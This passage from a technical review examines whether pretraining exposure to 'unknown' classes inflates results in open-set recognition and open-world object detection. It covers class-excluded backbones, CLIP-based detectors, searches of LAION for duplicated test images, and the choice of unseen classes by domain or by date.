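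The third used unbalanced training data, with far fewer images for some classes than for others. Excluding the unseen classes from pretraining raised the error rate by 2.1 points. The paper treats this increase as small, and it is small compared with the benefit of pretraining, since networks trained from scratch had error rates of 16% to 24%. But with those classes included in pretraining, the error rate was only 7% to 8%, so excluding them led to over a quarter more mistakes.

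In all three experiments, the excluded classes match the *known* classes of the test. The experiments therefore show how a recogniser performs when its known classes were absent from pretraining. An earlier study cited in the paper, by Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), similarly found that the benefits of pretraining for transfer learning in general remain after classes related to the new task are removed. None of these experiments measures whether a network can reject a class more easily if that class was in its pretraining data.

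The same paper also tests OOD detection, but without the 847-class backbone. For the CIFAR tests, the backbone was pretrained on the full ImageNet-1K. For the TinyImageNet tests, the researchers removed TinyImageNet's 200 classes from the pretraining set, but these are again the known classes. The table gives AUROC in per cent for three of the tests, with the backbone fully fine-tuned and the maximum softmax probability as the score.

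| Known classes | Unknown classes | Unknown classes in pretraining | No pretraining | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | many | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | nearly all | 75.5 | 75.3 |
| TinyImageNet | ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K | none | 72.7 | 71.7 |

In the second row, the backbone's labelled exposure came from images of the same size as the test images, and the AUROC did not improve. A difference in resolution therefore can't have hidden the effect of exposure, as Koch and colleagues suggested it might in tests with ordinary backbones. Either the exposure did not help the softmax score, or some harm from the pretraining cancelled its benefit.

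The last row fits poorly with the better-features hypothesis. The pretraining data included neither the known nor the unknown classes, and pretraining lowered the AUROC by a point. However, the network and images were small, and the pretraining data covered only 800 classes. On the NINCO classes absent from the pretraining data, backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21K did far better than backbones without that pretraining.

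The paper's averages make pretraining look more helpful because they include artificial images. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the average AUROC rose from 69.4% to 83.1%, mostly because of gains on two kinds of random noise, one of which rose from 48.8% to 96.5%. For unknown scenes from Places365 and LSUN, the AUROC rose by half a point or less.

### Rejection with a class-excluded backbone

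Kim and colleagues report AUROC for rejection only with the 611-class backbone. After every task except the last, they tested whether the network accepted images of the classes learned so far and rejected images of classes from later tasks. Those later classes were absent from both the pretraining and the training up to that point, so they were unseen in the strictest sense, as far as a manual search of ImageNet can ensure it.

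The paper's own method, MORE, gives each task's model an extra output for images that don't belong to that task, and trains that output on saved images from other tasks. It also uses the Mahalanobis distance to adjust the scores. Its AUROC averaged 82.2% over the five experiments, ranging from 79.7% on TinyImageNet with ten tasks to 88.1% on CIFAR-10. With the plain softmax score, PASS averaged 78.3% and DER++ averaged 78.1%.

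Lin and colleagues compared 20 detection methods on the same backbone. For each task, they treated the classes of all other tasks as unknown. ViM had the highest average AUROC at 91.0%, ahead of the maximum logit at 90.4% and the maximum softmax probability at 88.0%. This test is less strict than that of Kim and colleagues, because the shared adapters had already trained on some of the unknown classes, those from earlier tasks.

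Lin and colleagues divided TinyImageNet into ten tasks, giving each model 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, as in the usual open-set split. The maximum logit reached 88.5%, compared with 83.0% for the network that Vaze and colleagues trained from scratch. The adapters' earlier training and the change of architecture may account for some of the difference, but the result suggests that a pretrained backbone can help reject unknown classes that were absent from its pretraining data.

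Neither paper reports these AUROCs for the backbone pretrained on all of ImageNet, although Lin and colleagues used that backbone to measure accuracy. Across the 20 methods they compared, each additional point of AUROC went with 1.5 to 3.4 points of incremental accuracy, depending on the dataset. If the same relation held between backbones, the 5.9 points of accuracy that TPL gained from the full-ImageNet backbone on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks would correspond, very roughly, to two to four points of AUROC. That difference would reflect both exposure to the unknown classes and the larger, more varied pretraining set.

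A non-exhaustive search for newer removal experiments found none that compared the AUROC for rejecting unknown classes between a backbone pretrained on the full dataset and one pretrained without those classes, and none that used a matched control.

The test images for such an experiment already exist. Lin and colleagues turned 380 of the 389 removed classes into an additional benchmark of full-sized photographs, and the CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images each. With 10,000 known and 10,000 unknown images and an AUROC near 85%, the standard formula gives a sampling error of about 0.3 points. This is small enough to detect an exposure effect of one point, provided that several pretraining runs of each kind differed by less than one point.

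## Web-scale backbones, whose training classes cannot be listed

To build a class-excluded backbone, researchers must find every image of the excluded classes and then pretrain the network without them. With ImageNet, they can start from a list of class names. CLIP's training data has no such list, and OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-caption pairs. LAION-400M, which was used to train some versions of OpenCLIP, is public, but its roughly 407 million web images have captions instead of class labels. A search for "goldfinch" would miss a photograph of goldfinches captioned "breakfast visitors" and would return signs for pubs named after the bird. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, so there are no captions to search.

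Even if a search found every image of the unknown classes, researchers would still have to remove them and pretrain on hundreds of millions of others, more than once. Most have instead tried precautions that take less compute.

### Pretraining without labels in open-world detection

One precaution is to use a backbone pretrained without labels. This precaution is common in open-world object detection, where a detector draws a box around each object in a photograph, classifies the known ones and marks the rest "unknown". People then label some of the unknown objects, and the detector learns them as known classes.

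The usual test divides the 80 classes of COCO, a photograph collection, into four groups. The detector learns one group at a time, and classes in later groups count as unknown until it reaches them. The annotators labelled only these 80 classes, so a detector that marks an unlabelled lamp post as an unknown object may be right. Researchers therefore usually report recall, the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector finds. Recall doesn't penalise false alarms, and it can't be converted into an AUROC.

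In *OW-DETR*, Gupta, Narayan and colleagues (2022) used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K with DINO. They chose DINO, which uses no labels, because labelled pretraining could break the rules of the task if its classes overlapped with the unknown ones. Their supplement compares this backbone with a supervised ResNet-50 pretrained on the same dataset. The table gives recall on unknown objects and mean average precision (mAP, the standard measure of detection accuracy) on known ones, in per cent.

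| Groups learned | Unknown recall, supervised | Unknown recall, DINO | Known mAP, supervised | Known mAP, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 40.2 | 42.9 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

The supervised backbone had lower recall on unknown objects than DINO at every stage, the opposite of what we would expect if labelled exposure made those objects easier to find. But it was also worse on the known classes, so DINO may just be the stronger backbone for detection. The differences are small, and the comparison includes no measure of spread over repeated runs.

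A detector has the extra task of finding an unknown object before it can reject it, so this result does not necessarily contradict the large advantage that Miyai and colleagues found for supervised backbones. With recall below 8%, OW-DETR usually failed to find an unknown object and mark it as unknown.

Leaving out the labels doesn't remove exposure as defined here. ImageNet-1K includes zebras and elephants, which are unknown in the first stage of the COCO test, and DINO trained on those photographs. OW-DETR also uses the backbone's response to an object to decide what counts as unknown. During training, it proposes 100 boxes per image and sets aside those that match labelled known objects. It scores each remaining box b by

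s(b) = the average of A over the area of b,

where A is the backbone's feature map averaged over its channels. The five boxes with the highest scores become training examples of "unknown". If pretraining on zebras makes the backbone respond more strongly to them, zebras are more likely to be among the five.

One could look for such an effect without a new backbone by comparing recall on zebras and giraffes. Both are unknown in the first stage, but ImageNet-1K has a class only for zebras. This would be a simple first check, although two animals are too few to support a firm conclusion.

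The same procedure exposes the detector to unknown classes a second time, in the task's own training images. These COCO photographs of known objects often also contain unlabelled objects from unknown classes, which OW-DETR is designed to find. Removing the unknown classes from pretraining therefore wouldn't make them unseen.

Gupta and colleagues were also concerned about leakage between related classes. The original test puts horses in the first group and zebras in the second, so the detector learns a close relative of an unknown class. In one example, the detector locates zebras and giraffes accurately but labels them as horses. They made a stricter division that keeps all the animals together. First-stage recall fell from 7.5% on the original division to 5.7% on the stricter one for OW-DETR, and from 4.9% to 1.5% for ORE, an earlier detector. Some of that drop may come from keeping related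 classes together, and some from using a different set of unknown objects.

Other researchers have since kept the DINO backbone as much for convenience as on principle. *Video Instance Segmentation in an Open-World* (2023) uses it in a detection experiment "for a fair comparison" with OW-DETR.

### Detectors pretrained on everyday objects

The COCO test is much easier for detectors built on web-scale models. In *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zohar, Lozano and colleagues (2023) tested OWL-ViT, which finds objects that match a text prompt. OWL-ViT starts from CLIP and learns detection from two large collections of labelled boxes, Objects365 and Visual Genome. The researchers gave it the names of the known classes and tried several prompts for the unknown ones. The table shows first-stage recall on unknown objects, in per cent.

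| Prompt for unknown objects | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 58.6 | 69.0 |
| ImageNet class names, except the known classes | 63.3 | 74.8 |
| Names guessed by a language model | 66.9 | 79.0 |
| True names of the unknown classes | 71.5 | 85.7 |

OW-DETR's recall on the same test was 7.5%. The language model received only the names of the known classes, yet its guesses brought the larger detector within seven points of the result with the true names. COCO's unknown classes are evidently easy to guess from its known ones.

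Zohar and colleagues state that such detectors have inevitably seen the "unknown" objects in pretraining, so the detectors' results aren't directly comparable with those of older methods. They also note that it is hard to determine how much a CLIP-based detector has been exposed to a particular object. Miyai and colleagues met the same problem with CLIP.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *YOLO-UniOW*, raised recall further. Their detector compares image regions with text embeddings, the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces for words. They pretrained it on Objects365 and GoldG, another collection that links text to image regions, and then took three steps:

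1. Tune the embedding of the word "object" on the pretraining data, treating every labelled box as an "object" whatever its class.
2. Use this embedding to find objects in the COCO training images, and discard boxes that largely overlap with labelled known objects or have very low scores.
3. Train a separate "unknown" embedding on the boxes that remain.

Replacing the untuned word "object" with the trained "unknown" embedding raised the first-stage recall of the small version of the detector from 48.8% to 80.6%. The rest of the detector stayed frozen.

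Objects365 has 365 everyday categories, which very probably include most of COCO's classes. If so, the detector had trained with labelled boxes around objects from categories it later treated as unknown. This is much stronger exposure than a backbone gets from unlabelled photographs, because the detector has learned to find these objects as well as represent them. Leaving COCO's photographs out of the pretraining data would keep the detector from training on the test images, but it could still learn the classes from Objects365.

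Liu and colleagues trained a conventional detector, YOLOv10, with labels for both the known and the unknown classes. In the first stage, its recall on the unknown classes was 61.5%, well below the 80.6% of their own method. In the next two stages it was 84.2% and 83.9%, against 80.8% and 79.9%. So their own method did roughly as well without task labels for the unknown classes as YOLOv10 did with them. They attribute their method's ability to rich semantic knowledge from pretraining, some of which is presumably about the unknown classes themselves.

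On nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes, the same small detector found only 37.5% and 30.0% of unknown objects in the two stages that contain them. Crowded streets, bad weather and partly hidden objects could explain the drop without any difference in exposure.

### Searching for copies of the test images

For a public collection such as LAION, researchers can at least check whether it contains the test images. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, did this by computing a CLIP feature vector for each test image and searching the pretraining set for the vectors with the highest cosine similarity. They counted a pair as an exact copy, or "hard" leakage, at a similarity of 0.98 or above, and as a near copy, or "soft" leakage, from 0.95 up to 0.98.

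The method was tested on 5,000 photographs from Flickr30k, a set of captioned images. At the 0.95 threshold, it found every unaltered copy but only 16% of copies that had been cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered.

It can also match photographs that aren't copies. The highest false positive rate in the check was about two in ten million pairs, but a search of LAION involves 407 million possible pairs for each test image, enough to produce false matches even at that rate. Ramos and colleagues describe many near copies as showing the same person or object in a different pose. These are different photographs, so training on one can be more like ordinary exposure to the class than like training on a duplicate of the test image.

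The search found copies or near copies in LAION of 4.6% of ImageNet's test images, 4.6% of COCO's, 1.8% of Flickr30k's and 10.7% of OpenImages'. Ramos and colleagues then tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION by having it classify ImageNet's validation images using class names.

| ImageNet validation images | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.2 |
| Exact copies in LAION | 271 | 60.2 |
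| Random sample of the same size | 271 | 53.5 |
| Near copies in LAION | 2,281 | 67.7 |
| Random sample of the same size | 2,281 | 54.8 |

The gain for exact copies is six points, about twice the standard error of an accuracy measured on 271 images. The gain for near copies is 13.5 points, far too large to be due to chance. Ramos and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model benefits from having trained on these images.

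But the leaked images may also be easier. A photograph with a near-duplicate on the web is more likely to be a standard view of a common object, and the random samples control for the number of images but not for their difficulty. If memorisation were the only cause, we would also expect a larger gain for exact copies than for near copies, but the gain was larger for near copies. Testing the same 2,281 images with a model trained on other data would show how much easier they are.

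Without the near copies, accuracy was 53.5%, only 0.6 points lower than on the whole set. Even if training on near copies caused the entire difference, it would barely change most comparisons between models.

A copy of a test image in the training set can lower accuracy if the two copies have different labels. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images with an exact copy in ImageNet's training set, and 778 of them had a different label in the training set. A supervised ResNet-50 predicted the validation label for only 29% of these 778 images, compared with 80% for the whole validation set. Many of the 778 probably fit both labels, but a network choosing evenly between the two would match the validation label about half the time. The lower figure suggests that the network had learned the training labels of these particular photographs.

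An open-set test can pass a duplicate check even if the backbone has trained on every one of its unknown classes. If researchers delete a leaked goldfinch photograph from the test, the backbone will still have trained on thousands of other goldfinch photographs. The search found no copy in LAION for about 95% of ImageNet's test images, but hardly any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can be missing from 407 million web photographs.

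It is also unclear whether copies of unknown images raise or lower AUROC. Ramos and colleagues measured classification and the matching of images to captions, two tasks in which familiarity with an image should help. An open-set recogniser has no output for the class named in the copied image's caption, so familiarity could raise or lower the image's score, as it could for an exposed class.

### Unknown classes from outside the pretraining data

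The alternative is to keep the backbone and choose unknown classes that it hasn't seen. *CONCLAD* does this for a form of category discovery, in which a system detects images of new classes and sorts them into separate classes. As a second precaution, it uses two frozen backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K without labels, a ResNet-50 trained with SwAV and a small Vision Transformer trained with DINO. In the Office-31 discovery test described earlier, removing the new classes from the pretraining data of a *supervised* backbone lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6 points, so it isn't clear that either precaution matters much for discovery.

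The method fits a small set of typical directions to the features of each class and measures the error in reconstructing an image's features from them. A large error for every old class suggests that the image belongs to a new one. People label at most about 1% of the incoming images, and the detector trains on these and on its own most confident predictions. Like CROW, it has therefore trained on images of the new classes before the test.

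The table gives the average AUROC with the ResNet-50, in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes used | In ImageNet-1K? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K subset | 50 of the largest classes outside ImageNet-1K | no | 96.0 |
| iNaturalist plants | 20 species | no | 73.6 |
| EuroSAT satellite images | 10 types of land use | no | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 broad classes | many | 80.6 |

The three datasets chosen to avoid overlap differ by up to 26 points, and CIFAR-100, an exception kept because it is popular, falls between them. Any effect of exposure therefore cannot be separated from the differences between datasets.

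According to the paper, excluding overlapping classes guarantees a clean ImageNet-21K subset, since ImageNet-21K contains all of ImageNet-1K. Classes such as "police dog" make this doubtful, because their photographs mostly show a breed that is in ImageNet-1K. Whether the precaution works also depends on the backbone. If CLIP replaced the ResNet-50, the plant species would probably count as exposed, because photographs of them are common on the web.

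Zohar and colleagues tried to find classes unfamiliar to CLIP-based detectors by using unusual kinds of image. Their benchmark covers sea creatures, aerial photographs, a video game, surgical instruments and X-rays of hands. In each set, they treat the more common half of the classes as known and the rest as unknown. They report mAP, which penalises false alarms, because the possible unknowns are better defined than in COCO.

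Their own method, FOMO, asks a language model for attributes of the known classes, such as shape or texture, and uses up to 100 example images per known class to select and adjust the useful ones. An object is likely to be unknown if it clearly has some of these attributes but fits none of the known classes:

p(unknown) = [1 − max over c of p(c)] × max over a of p(a),

where c runs over the known classes and a over the attributes.

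The table shows the larger OWL-ViT's mAP on unknown objects, in per cent. The second column shows the share of class names that appear in the text encoder's vocabulary, a very rough measure of how common the names are.

| Images | Names in vocabulary | OWL-ViT given the true names | FOMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea creatures | 100 | 34.8 | 18.2 |
| Aerial photographs | 55 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Video game | 36 | 12.4 | 30.4 |
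| Hand X-rays | 15 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Surgical instruments | 8 | 2.4 | 12.0 |

Sea creatures have the most common names and the best results with true names, but the aerial photographs don't fit this pattern. Their classes include stadiums and ships, which must have appeared many times in CLIP's training data, though mostly photographed from the ground. As with the small CIFAR images, exposure to a class seems to help much less when the test images are of an unfamiliar type.

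Zohar and colleagues infer from the poor results that the benchmark lies outside what these models were trained on. That is reasonable for X-rays and surgery, but a low score doesn't prove that a class was absent from pretraining. Some of the benchmark's classes, such as sharks, penguins and stingrays, certainly appear in web photographs. Unusual domains also make a test harder in several ways, so a detector may fail on surgical instruments for reasons other than lack of exposure.

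### Unknown classes chosen by date

Choosing test images by date gives a firmer guarantee than choosing them by domain, because a backbone can't have trained on photographs taken after its training data was collected. According to Ramos and colleagues, OpenAI checked CLIP and found duplicates of training images in nearly all the test sets it examined, at rates of up to 21.5%. The exceptions were synthetic datasets and two created after CLIP's training data was collected, ObjectNet and Hateful Memes.

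In an open-set test, the classes must be new to the model, not just the images. ObjectNet's images were new to CLIP, but they show household objects, which CLIP had already seen in training. The DNA experiment by Fort and colleagues used bacteria discovered after 2016 as its new classes.

Newly described species and newly released products are the natural equivalents for photographs, but both need checking. People may have photographed a species for decades under another species' name before a biologist described it. Pictures of a product can circulate before its release. A new phone may also look almost exactly like last year's, in which case the backbone has been trained on a close relative of the unknown class, though not on the class itself.

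Dates would also allow a rough substitute for the removal experiment. Suppose that developers trained backbone A on images collected up to 2021 and backbone B on images collected up to 2025. A researcher could build a recogniser on each, with the same known phones, and test it on two groups of unknown phones: new ones released in 2023 and old ones released in 2015. Only B has been exposed to the new phones, while both have been exposed to the old ones. If A(new) is the AUROC of the first recogniser on the new phones, and so on, the effect of exposure is roughly

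e = [B(new) − A(new)] − [B(old) − A(old)].

If A scores 80% on the new phones and 84% on the old ones, and B scores 88% and 89%, then B leads by 8 points on the new phones and 5 on the old ones, so e is 8 − 5 = 3 points. The other 5 points of B's lead on the new phones would come from its better features.

This assumes that better features help both groups equally, which is less likely when one group starts closer to 100%. B will also have trained on more photographs of the old phones than A, which would make the estimate too low if extra exposure helps. But researchers could run the test on published backbones without access to the pretraining data, as long as the developers state when they collected it.
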